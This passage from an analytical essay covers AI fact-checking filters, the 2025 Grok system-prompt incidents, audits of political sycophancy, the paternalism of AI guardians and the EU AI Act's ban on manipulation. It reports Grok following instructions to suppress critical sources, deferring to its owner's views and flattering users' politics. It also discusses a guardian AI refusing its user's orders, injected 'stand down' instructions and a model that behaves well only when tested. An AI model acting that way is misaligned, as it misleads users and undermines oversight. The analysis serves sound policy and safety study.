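This doesn't mean Grok is wrong about four posts in ten, because professionals often disagree about disputed posts, which leaves no firm standard for scoring it. Wack and Warren also gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it couldn't resolve. That agreement doesn't establish that Grok is accurate, since two AIs that search the same web pages can make the same mistakes.

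Grok has struggled with breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory verdicts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated images and at other times gave accurate answers that cited human fact-checkers. Users often can't tell where an answer came from. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

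In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, however, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to it, which did not happen with Perplexity. But AI fact-checks don't always help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that an older model's checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

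### The incidents of 2025

Grok has a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that its developer places ahead of every conversation. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out that a developer can change such a prompt instantly, without retraining the model.

In February 2025, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said in a post that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation, and that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. He later deleted the post, but the independent AI researcher Simon Willison quotes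 it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an accusation that the country's government calls unfounded. The next night, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to tighten that process, publish Grok's prompts and have a team monitor its answers around the clock.

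PolitiFact reported that two months later Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and that xAI temporarily took it offline. The company said it had noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. It blamed instructions to match the tone of the post, to keep replies engaging and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that the last of these instructions had never been in the prompts xAI had published. Neumann and colleagues traced what happened to a similar line that xAI had published, which encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them. xAI deleted that line on 9 July and added a reworded version on 12 July.

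That same week, xAI released Grok 4, which sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and Gaza. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked up what xAI or Musk thought (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 15 July, xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If xAI's explanation is correct, nobody had told Grok to defer to its owner. A filter could come to reflect its operator's politics in the same way, without anyone intending it.

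### A less visible change in 2026

Instructions are only one way to change a model's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six assistants with scripted users who were identical except for the political views they revealed in small talk. Timoneda had also saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 and could compare them with Grok 4.3's responses in July.

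Grok 3 seldom took a position on abortion. When it did, it largely agreed with users on both sides. On a scale from 0 (most anti-abortion) to 10 (most pro-choice), its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still agreed with strong conservatives (0.8), but gave liberals answers near the middle (3.9 to 4.7). If a refusal counts as 5, the overall average barely moved, from 5.1 to 4.7, so reporting only the average would have hidden the change. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the test on Grok 3 because xAI no longer offers that model.

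Grok 4.3 also changed its answers on climate change, scoring 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when users revealed no views but 6.8 when they were strongly sceptical. The other five assistants stayed above 9.4 with the same sceptics. A sceptic who relies on Grok to check climate claims may therefore get weaker corrections than someone who states no view. However, the bot that replies on X may behave differently from the version Timoneda tested.

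Grok doesn't side with conservatives on everything. In July 2026, it refused a pro-Trump influencer's demand to accept that the 2020 election was stolen, according to Raw Story's *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump* (2026).

### What the operator of a filter controls

An aligned filter does not protect people from developers who intend to mislead them. Grok went wrong in February 2025 because it followed an instruction. Buterin and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether anyone can build a trustworthy protective AI in time. Even if someone can, people would still have to ask who controls its instructions.

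Those orders take effect everywhere at once. A biased editor affects one newspaper's readers, and other newspapers can contradict what it prints. Grok does 8,000 checks a day, so an instruction that distorted its verdicts on every subject would produce thousands of bad verdicts within a day. An operator can also choose who gets help. Wack and Warren note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high.

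People noticed the May change quickly because Grok kept mentioning South Africa in conversations about other things. An omission is much harder to notice. If a filter on someone's phone hid every article that criticised its maker, the user would see an ordinary news feed and might never find out.

It is also hard to prove that a political filter is biased. Whether a link leads to a page that steals passwords is a matter of fact, but political writing can mislead through emphasis alone. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, describe an Ohio governor signing a law against most abortions. Grokipedia introduces the governor as a "longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia just reports the signing. A program that classifies political text rated the first sentence as almost certainly written by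 a supporter of conservatives and the second as almost certainly not. A fact-checker would have nothing to correct in either sentence, so a company could easily defend a slanted rule about such sentences as a reasonable judgment call.

Grok has less power than a filter of this kind. It gives verdicts when users ask for them, and the disputed post stays where everyone can read it. Because its replies are public, users can compare them and researchers can collect thousands of them. A filter that screened private messages would leave no such public record. Grok's replies changed quickly after it was given bad instructions, which is a fair warning about filters, but there isn't much comfort in how quickly people caught the problem.

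### Publishing instructions and keeping a record

Publishing a filter's instructions would expose an operator who explicitly tells it to favour someone, as happened with Grok in February 2025. This works only if the published text is what the system uses, and in July 2025 it wasn't. Willison suggests updating the public copy automatically whenever xAI changes the prompt. An outside auditor would still need to confirm that the copy matches the prompt in use.

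The promise to publish seems to have weakened since. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* listed xAI's public collection as last changed six months earlier. In April, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. Published instructions also can't reveal a slant that comes from training, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. If a filter's instructions were published, scammers could read them and write messages that get through.

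A record of withheld messages would reveal silent blocking that published instructions might not. X already keeps something similar for Community Notes, its system for volunteers to write corrections to posts. The company publishes the notes and the code that determines which ones to display. Outsiders need this data to count the notes that X doesn't display. Wack and Warren found that volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming that posts in their sample were accurate, and that X had displayed none of them. The code allows X to display only notes that call a post misleading.

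A personal filter could keep a list of what it blocked or rewrote, with the original text and a reason. Few people would read the list every day, but users could search it if they suspected a problem. Groups of users could also pool their totals to see whether one party's messages were blocked more often. The full list should stay on the user's device, since it would contain private messages. The filter's operator could leave items off the list, so senders would need a way to check whether their messages had arrived.

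### Appeals and a choice of filters

An appeal lets someone challenge a particular decision, such as when a filter blocks a charity's honest leaflet as manipulation. Appeals would catch individual mistakes and unfair treatment of a particular sender. But people can appeal only decisions they know about, so appeals depend on the filter's operator telling senders or users what the filter has blocked.

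Appeals also work better for facts than for political judgments. The fact-checkers in the revised study disagreed with one another about 41% of the time. If a single reviewer heard each appeal, the result would often depend on who that reviewer was. A panel would be fairer but slower. Even if people challenged only 1% of Grok's 8,000 daily verdicts, the panel would have 80 cases a day.

Another approach is to let people switch filters. In 2020, a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware" for social networks. The network would carry everyone's posts, and each user would choose an outside organisation to rank or filter them. The group wanted to reduce the platforms' power over political speech without giving that power to the government. If AI filters worked this way, one bad instruction would reach fewer people, and users could leave an operator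 they no longer trusted.

People on X already have a small choice of this kind, because they can ask either Grok or Perplexity. Renault and colleagues found that, on posts both bots rated in 2025, the bots agreed 52.6% of the time, while one rated the post "true" and the other "false" 13.6% of the time. Such disagreements can alert users to a problem. However, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. If people choose filters that suit their politics, competition will encourage slants that users like and discourage only those they dislike.

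Middleware also wouldn't help much if most of the competing filters ran on the same underlying model. Each filter a person tries needs access to their messages, which gives another company the chance to misuse them.

### Public tests of honesty

Users can't choose well between filters unless they can compare them. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes "epistemic virtue evals", public tests that would show which AI systems most reliably avoid bias, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also proposes tools that would trace where a claim came from and show how reliable its source has been on that subject. These tools would help users notice when a filter presents a bad source as reliable.

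Timoneda's audit is close to a working version of the test for bias and sycophancy. It measures whether an assistant answers some users more readily than others, and whether its position moves towards the user's. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own tests of political bias, but these vary the wording of the question, not the identity of the person asking, so they could miss an assistant that is balanced on average but flatters each side in private.

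Tests also need to measure each subject separately. Suppose Grok and Perplexity both check 1,000 posts and flatly contradict each other on 136, the 2025 rate. If an operator then made Grok contradict Perplexity on all 20 posts about one politician, the total would rise only to about 153, an increase that could easily be due to chance. On those 20 posts alone, contradictions would rise from about 3 to 20.

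*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a way to detect ideological steering from outside. To test it, the researchers rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and the results suggest that the method works on long, realistic prompts. They tried only one such rewrite, and a company hiding a slant might make a subtler one.

Testers have to use the same product as the public. After the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported errors by several chatbots, OpenAI and Google objected that it had accessed their models through channels meant for developers. The objection has some merit, because Renault and colleagues found that the versions of Grok available to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

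Regular public tests would be the best way to catch a lasting slant, including one that comes from training rather than a published prompt. A test run once per release would miss a change like the one in May 2025, so someone also has to monitor Grok continuously. Indicator's public dashboard tracks the posts people most often ask Grok to check and how it typically replies. But neither method would reveal an operator who misled only a few chosen people, because testers who can pose as a typical liberal or conservative can't easily pose as a particular politician whose AI adviser lies about an aide.

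## Personal AI guardians, autonomy and paternalism

If a filter were perfectly aligned and no company could misuse it, the trust-transfer reply would no longer apply, but people might still object that the filter replaces its user's judgment with its own. How serious that objection is depends on what the filter does when the user disagrees with it, and on whether it serves what the user wants now, what they will approve of later, or what is good for them.

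### Three proposals and their standards

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes "choice engines". A person describes what they want, such as a laptop that costs less than $1,200 and runs for eight hours, and gets a recommendation or a short list. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) argues that AI could use such engines to correct mistakes that harm people's future selves. In one study he cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Sunstein judges choices by people's welfare, which can differ from what they choose. A moderately paternalistic engine would make a bad choice harder, for example by requiring extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one would forbid it.

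Forethought's *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* (2026) describes five tools, including a "guardian angel" (not to be confused with Gwern's). It would watch a user's email, chats and documents for signs that they were about to do something risky, unkind or contrary to their stated values. Depending on the danger, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. It could also alert someone the user trusts. It is meant to serve what the user will endorse later, not what they want on impulse. A related tool would choose what people read, and would learn by asking them a few days later which items had been worthwhile.

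Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...*, want AI agents to replace the algorithms that decide what people see online. Those algorithms learn mostly from clicks, so they show people what is hard to resist. An agent could instead ask its user what they care about, search the whole web and explain its suggestions. It would be guided by the user's "considered preferences", meaning what they would choose with adequate information, more options and enough self-control, and by wider social values, such as support for democratic debate. Lazar's *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls such agents "attention guardians" and suggests that they could be modestly paternalistic if they were open about it.

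| Proposal | Standard | If the user disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's choice engine | The user's welfare over time | They choose something else, unless the engine is highly paternalistic |
| Forethought's guardian angel | What the user will endorse later | They ignore the warning |
| Lazar and colleagues' agent | What the user would prefer on reflection | They override the suggestion or edit the agent's description of their preferences |

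Later endorsement is a poor standard for judging persuasion, because a successful persuader changes what people will endorse later. For example, most people who consulted the secretly biased advisers still called them helpful. A guardian that learned from such ratings would keep allowing those advisers. A better test would be whether people still approved of the advice after learning how the adviser had worked.

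Welfare is hard to measure. Sunstein acknowledges other research suggesting that car buyers do pay attention to fuel costs. If so, someone who buys a car that uses a lot of fuel may just like it, and a choice engine that treats the purchase as a mistake would override their taste. Considered preferences are uncertain too, since somebody has to estimate what the user would want with more self-control. Lazar and colleagues at least let users read and correct that estimate, although they admit that an AI's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer.

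### Mill's two arguments and a third

Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good. In *On Liberty*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments for this in Mill. The first is that people know their own circumstances better, and care more about their own interests, than anyone else does. The second is that choosing for oneself has value even when the choice is unwise, since Mill wrote that a person's way of life is best "because it is his own mode".

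A good enough AI would weaken the first argument, because it might remember someone's spending and medical history better than they do and have no stake in the outcome. The second argument doesn't depend on who knows more, so better AI wouldn't weaken it.

In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord takes a third argument from Mill, who held that judgment improves only with use. Someone who follows a choice engine's advice for ten years may make excellent purchases but lose the ability to tell whether the advice is good. A manipulative engine could then exploit them easily, because they would defer to it out of the same habit. McCord cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it.

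But unlike homework, most messages aren't meant to build skills. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that losing a skill can be harmless if people achieve more with the technology than they did without it. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions or form their own values. A filter that deletes fake parcel notices therefore deprives its user of very little worthwhile practice, while one that decides which arguments about rent control a voter sees could deprive the voter of a lot.

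### When protection becomes paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin suggests three conditions for calling an act paternalistic: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and it is done only for that person's good. A scam filter that someone installs, understands and can switch off fails the second condition, so it isn't paternalistic. The same filter probably would be paternalistic if a phone company silently turned it on for everyone's benefit, since Dworkin counts withholding information that people have a right to as a clear case of interference.

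Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist would stop someone from buying shares in a company that doesn't exist, because the purchase can't achieve what the buyer wants. Only a strong paternalist would stop someone from giving their savings to a real but eccentric religious group. Filters are easier to defend when they target only mistakes about means. Political persuasion often involves both means and ends. A voter who changes their mind about rent control may have accepted a false figure, or may have come to care more about tenants.

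A filter can also interfere with what people believe, whether or not they act on it. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends some such interference in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how people inquire into a question, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. Courts do this when they keep jurors from hearing about a defendant's earlier crimes, in case the jurors give them too much weight. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people can't be left to correct their own biases, because the overconfidence that leads them into error also makes them think they don't need help.

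This is a good argument against relying only on filters that people choose to install. But Ahlstrom-Vij also requires good evidence that the interference will improve some people's beliefs without making anyone's worse. That is a demanding test for a filter, because an average improvement would not be enough. The fact-checking watch would fail it because of its false alarms.

Emma Bullock, a critic of epistemic paternalism, asks why better beliefs should justify interference. If they matter because they improve people's lives, the interference is ordinary paternalism and faces the usual objections. If they matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that gives anyone the right to interfere. Bullock's dilemma seems right about most personal filters. The reason to stop someone from believing in a fake investment fund is that they would lose their savings, and few people would want a guardian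 to correct their harmless mistakes about medieval history against their will.

### Whether removing manipulation protects autonomy

Defenders of filters can reply that manipulation has already damaged the user's autonomy, so removing it restores their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own rather than products of manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts people's power to decide for themselves. On this view, a voter secretly steered by a chatbot was not exercising their own judgment in the first place.

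The reply supports less filtering than it first appears to. If the harm comes from hiding the influence, a warning that reveals it should remove much of the harm without blocking anything. A filter that quietly rewrites messages is itself a hidden influence, even if it is meant to help. The reply also gives no reason to block the AI that beat champion debaters, to the extent that it won openly with accurate facts.

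Filtering also depends on recognising manipulation, which even the DISARM researchers struggled to label consistently. A filter that blocks all suspected manipulation will sometimes block an honest argument, depriving the user of a reason they might have wanted to act on.

Whether a filter supports autonomy also depends on whether it acts before or after the person sees the message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a 1988 account by Dworkin in which autonomy includes the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. A monitor that asks "do you still want this, now that you know who is paying for the advice?" helps a person use that capacity, but if it blocks the message, the person has no chance to consider the question.

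### Choosing an adviser

People already let doctors, accountants and knowledgeable friends do some of their thinking. If someone freely chooses an AI to screen their messages, the decision to trust it is their own. Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that many people would rather delegate choices about matters such as health and pensions, and that forcing them to choose is itself paternalistic. This is a strong argument against banning personal filters to protect autonomy.

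But people need to be able to take the job back. Mill made an exception to his rule against paternalism for people who sell themselves into slavery, because that choice would end all later ones. Dworkin concludes that interference can be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom. A filter that anyone can dismiss is nothing like slavery, but McCord describes how dismissing it could become harder in practice. The more often the AI is right, the more sensible it is to defer to it, and the less practice users get at judging without it. Their preferences may also drift towards its recommendations until the two always agree, which users would experience as getting excellent advice.

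Consent also covers only what the user had in mind. Someone who installs a filter against scams has not agreed to let it screen political arguments, even if an update adds that ability. The editable description in Lazar and colleagues' proposal would help, because a user could find and delete a line such as "prefers not to see criticism of rent control". However, few people adjust the controls they already have on social media, and Lazar and colleagues concede that there is no easy way to give users more control without more work.

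### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his men tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin thinks the crew are entitled to ignore such an order, because Ulysses wanted to guard against changing his mind. Similarly, an AI guardian that ignores its user's later orders might be carrying out the user's own earlier decision.

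Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The story makes the question unusually easy to answer. Ulysses knew in advance what the danger was and how it would affect him, and he gave explicit orders about what to do if he changed his mind. The ropes had to hold only until the ship passed the island. Nothing the Sirens sang could be a good reason to join them.

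Political persuasion lacks the last of these features. Someone who tells a guardian in January never to let them be talked out of supporting rent control can't know what they will learn by June. Mill himself distrusted irreversible decisions that people make before they have the relevant experience. Advance binding therefore suits actions better than opinions. A person can sensibly decide never to transfer their savings on the same day a stranger asks them to, but they can't sensibly rule out being persuaded by any future argument about housing.

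### An order to stand down

In January, a retired man who once lost money to a fraud asks his AI guardian to block all investment pitches. In March, one gets through because it begins as a friendly chat with a stranger about gardening. Over three weeks, the stranger convinces him to put $40,000 into a new fund. He then orders the guardian to let him read the fund's messages and send the money. He explains that he was frightened in January and has since learned a lot about investing.

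All of that could be true. The guardian has three options:

| Response | What it assumes about his judgment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | His view in March is his own and replaces the one he held in January | A single pitch that gets through can switch off the protection |
| Delay for three days | A view that survives a pause and new information is probably his own | The stranger keeps working on him during the pause |
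| Refuse | His view in January was his own, and the pitch produced the one he holds in March | The guardian may be wrong, and he can't correct it |

If the guardian obeys his order to stand down, he stays in charge, which matters most if the guardian is faulty. But obeying also leaves him unprotected in the situation he got it for. The guardian should at least check that the order came from him. Lazar and colleagues note that no current system is immune to instructions hidden in messages, so the fund's next email could contain an order to stand down.

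The guardian's refusal is harder to justify than the crew's. Ulysses told his men to ignore his later orders, but the retired man only asked for a block on pitches and didn't say what to do if he changed his mind. A guardian that refuses him anyway is acting on a theory of what he really wants. Dworkin warns about such theories, which present interference as what the person would have chosen if fully rational and so make it look as if nobody interfered.

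The earlier wish isn't automatically the more authentic one either. The man may be right that fear drove his decision in January, and people do learn about investing. Sunstein treats a life as a single whole and rejects the idea that a person is a series of selves, which might leave the man in January with no special authority over the man in March. On Sunstein's view, both judgments belong to the man, but that doesn't settle which one the guardian should follow.

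Delaying a decision has the best support. Mill thought it right to stop a stranger who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn them. Soft paternalism, as this view is now called, allows the interference only long enough to find out whether the person knows about the danger and is acting voluntarily. Dworkin defends waiting periods before decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, partly because people know they go through temporary states in which they decide badly.

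A pause alone would probably not undo the persuasion, since part of a conversation's effect can last for a month or more, so the guardian should use the pause to give him information. It could look for the fund on the regulator's register, tell him if the gardener's photograph appears under several other names, and suggest that he call his daughter. If he knows all this and still wants to invest, soft paternalism requires the guardian to let him.

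The delay costs little if the fund is genuine. At a return of 5% a year, three days are worth:

$40,000 × 0.05 × 3/365 = about $16

If a delay would expose a fraud half the time, and a fraud would take the whole sum, the delay is worth $16 when the chance of fraud is more than about 0.08%, or one in 1,200. Waiting could cost more if a genuine offer expired within three days, but false urgency is a standard sales trick. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, it recommended phrases like "Only a few left".

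His order also contains two requests with very different stakes. He can stop reading the fund's messages tomorrow, but he may never recover the $40,000. The guardian could therefore unblock the messages immediately, with a warning, and delay only the payment. This follows Dworkin's principle that whoever interferes should choose the least restrictive way of achieving the goal. However, the messages may persuade him further while he waits.

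The three proposed systems would probably handle his order differently. Lazar and colleagues' agent would obey, because users can override it. Forethought's guardian angel would warn him explicitly and perhaps alert his daughter. Sunstein's moderately paternalistic engine would make him click through several questions, and the highly paternalistic version would block the payment.

The guardian could have avoided much of the difficulty by asking him in January what to do if he later told it to stop. He could have chosen a three-day delay for payments above $1,000, named his daughter as the person to consult, and set the arrangement to expire after a year unless he renewed it. The guardian would then be following his instructions, whichever of his judgments was more authentic. He might still have chosen badly, but the expiry date would limit how long a bad choice lasted.

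### Whether boosts are paternalistic too

Boosts can raise the same concerns, because somebody still decides what to teach and when to warn, even though the final judgment is left to the person. A course on manipulation that took every example from one political party would also teach its students to distrust that party. A browser company that showed a warning before conversations with political chatbots, but not with shopping assistants, would similarly be choosing for its users which chatbots to distrust.

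Compulsory lessons can be paternalistic in the full sense. Dworkin's examples of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include a philosophy department that makes students take logic against their wishes and only for their own good. Warnings are a milder case. Dworkin argues that laws requiring honest labels are not paternalistic, because they only supply information that a rational person would want. But people don't always want such information. In a study that Sunstein cites, the average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks.

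Those warnings also had less effect on people who struggled with self-control than on people who didn't. A general notice about chatbots could likewise make careful people more careful without helping the most persuadable. An AI could target warnings at the people who need them, but it would have to know who is easy to persuade, and a persuader could use that information just as well.

Making boosts voluntary avoids compulsion but misses many of the people who would benefit. Mill observed that "those who most need to be made wiser and better, usually desire it least". Forethought expects the same problem with its tools for reflection, and adds that officials and AI company staff may be among those who never use them. If Sunstein is right that people may reasonably prefer to delegate, then a government that offered lessons but banned filters, leaving everyone to rely on their own judgment,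 would also be imposing its view of how people should think.

Boosts can be paternalistic, but the people they affect can find and reject their mistakes more easily than a filter's. Someone who has learned lateral reading can use it to look up who paid for the course, and may decide that the examples were unfair. A user can't check a filter's maker this way if the filter has already removed the evidence.

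## The European ban on manipulative AI and other limits on the persuader

Training and filters leave the persuader free to try whatever works, but a law can restrict the persuader directly. If nobody could run the chatbot that befriended the retired man, he would not need better judgment or a guardian to keep his $40,000. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, for example, has banned certain manipulative AI since February 2025.

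### What the ban covers

The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly for people to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments by the European Parliament extended the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques. The European Commission's guidelines list four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

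1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

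The ban does not require anyone to intend the manipulation, so it can apply to a misaligned persuader as well as to a dishonest company. The Commission's examples include a system that learns manipulative tactics from its training data and one that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises are usually too minor to count, but the harm from a chatbot that encourages suicide or sells fraudulent products could easily qualify.

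Wider harm to society can strengthen the case for applying the ban, but the Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant, so the ban is poorly suited to mass political persuasion. A covert chatbot could change the result of a close election by shifting opinion slightly, yet an authority might not find any voter who suffered significant harm.

### A chatbot that gives only true facts

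Suppose the campaign against rent control runs its chatbot in an EU country. Everything the chatbot says is true, but it mentions only the cities where building slowed after rent control.

The campaign is using an AI system, so the case meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is less clear. The Commission recommends EU consumer law as a guide, and under that law even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. But the Commission also exempts lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about the system's objectives. Voters expect a campaign's chatbot to be one-sided if it identifies itself, but they have no reason to expect this if it poses as a neutral guide to housing.

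To meet the third condition, an authority would need to show a plausible link between the selective facts and a decision. Experiments that measure how much such arguments change people's views could help. The case would probably fail on the fourth condition. A tenant might pay more rent if the campaign won, but one person's changed vote would hardly ever decide the result.

The same technique looks different when money is at stake:

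| Chatbot that gives only true but one-sided facts | Manipulative or deceptive? | Significant harm? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign's chatbot that says who runs it | Probably not | Hard to show | Legal |
| Campaign's chatbot that poses as neutral | Probably | Hard to show | Legal under this article |
| Investment adviser that hides a fund's likely collapse | Probably | Yes, if clients lose their savings | Banned |

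These answers are inferences from the guidelines, which are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Commission favours a narrow reading because the ban carries the Act's highest fines.

An AI that won arguments openly with accurate evidence would be legal under the ban, however persuasive it became. That seems right, since banning it would deprive people of good arguments. But it means the ban does not stop AI from becoming a superhuman persuader. The ban also mostly does not cover the selective use of evidence on political questions.

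### No known cases so far

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. A company can face a fine of €35 million, or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million.

There seems to be no published decision or fine under Article 5(1)(a) as of early December 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports formal investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators, but these concern AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made with Grok.

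The lack of cases might mean that the ban deters companies, but it could equally mean that violations are hard to find. An authority would need records of private conversations and evidence that the conversations changed someone's decision. Complaints depend on people noticing the manipulation, and many people find a secretly biased adviser helpful.

An amendment published in July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5, and these have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, so they do little about persuasive chatbots. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a larger enforcement role. That could help if national authorities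 lack the staff to investigate a large developer.

A separate article of the Act requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are talking to AI. The Commission thinks this reduces the risk of deception and of distorted opinions. The rule may well stop a chatbot from passing as someone's relative. But people who see only an AI label are about as easy to persuade as people who see no label. A statement of the chatbot's purpose would be more useful than the disclosure the EU requires.

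### What the code of practice asks of developers

Article 5 applies to particular systems and uses. The EU also wants developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for dangers before they cause harm. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies that sign it should do this.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. They must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios of how each risk could arise.

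This is usefully broader than the ban in that a developer must consider influence on elections even if no single voter would suffer significant harm. However, the developer is also the first to judge what is acceptable, and there is no agreed test for dangerous manipulation. Google and OpenAI have responded quite differently.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers its safety framework covers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, sets the threshold at a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm by doing so. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

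If a model reached the threshold, Google would release it only after an internal review found the remaining risk acceptable. One factor in the review is whether competitors' public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every company followed it, the first careless release would loosen the limit for all of them.

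Google DeepMind (2026) describes how Google tests its models for manipulation on people. Google measures participants' attitudes, randomly assigns them to one of three groups, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. One group uses no AI, one talks to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and one talks to a model without that steering. The tests measure how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. The second measure is valuable because it could reveal a model that manipulates people without being told to. The AI Act permits this kind of research before a product's release, but real-world testing must follow the Act's special rules.

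The framework treats manipulation as misuse, meaning that a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. It separately covers models that might escape human control, with thresholds based on stealth and on the ability to do AI research. Neither category covers the politician's AI adviser, because nobody is misusing it and the thresholds don't measure how much people trust a model.

Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, reasoning that the harm would unfold fairly slowly and that society could defend itself. But supporters of boosts and supporters of filters disagree about whether society can defend itself. If the ceiling argument is right and good filters arrive late, Google's reason for moderate protection becomes much weaker.

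### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were before releasing them, and by then its recent models had reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

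OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria and mostly needs solutions at the level of society. As it explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it handles persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

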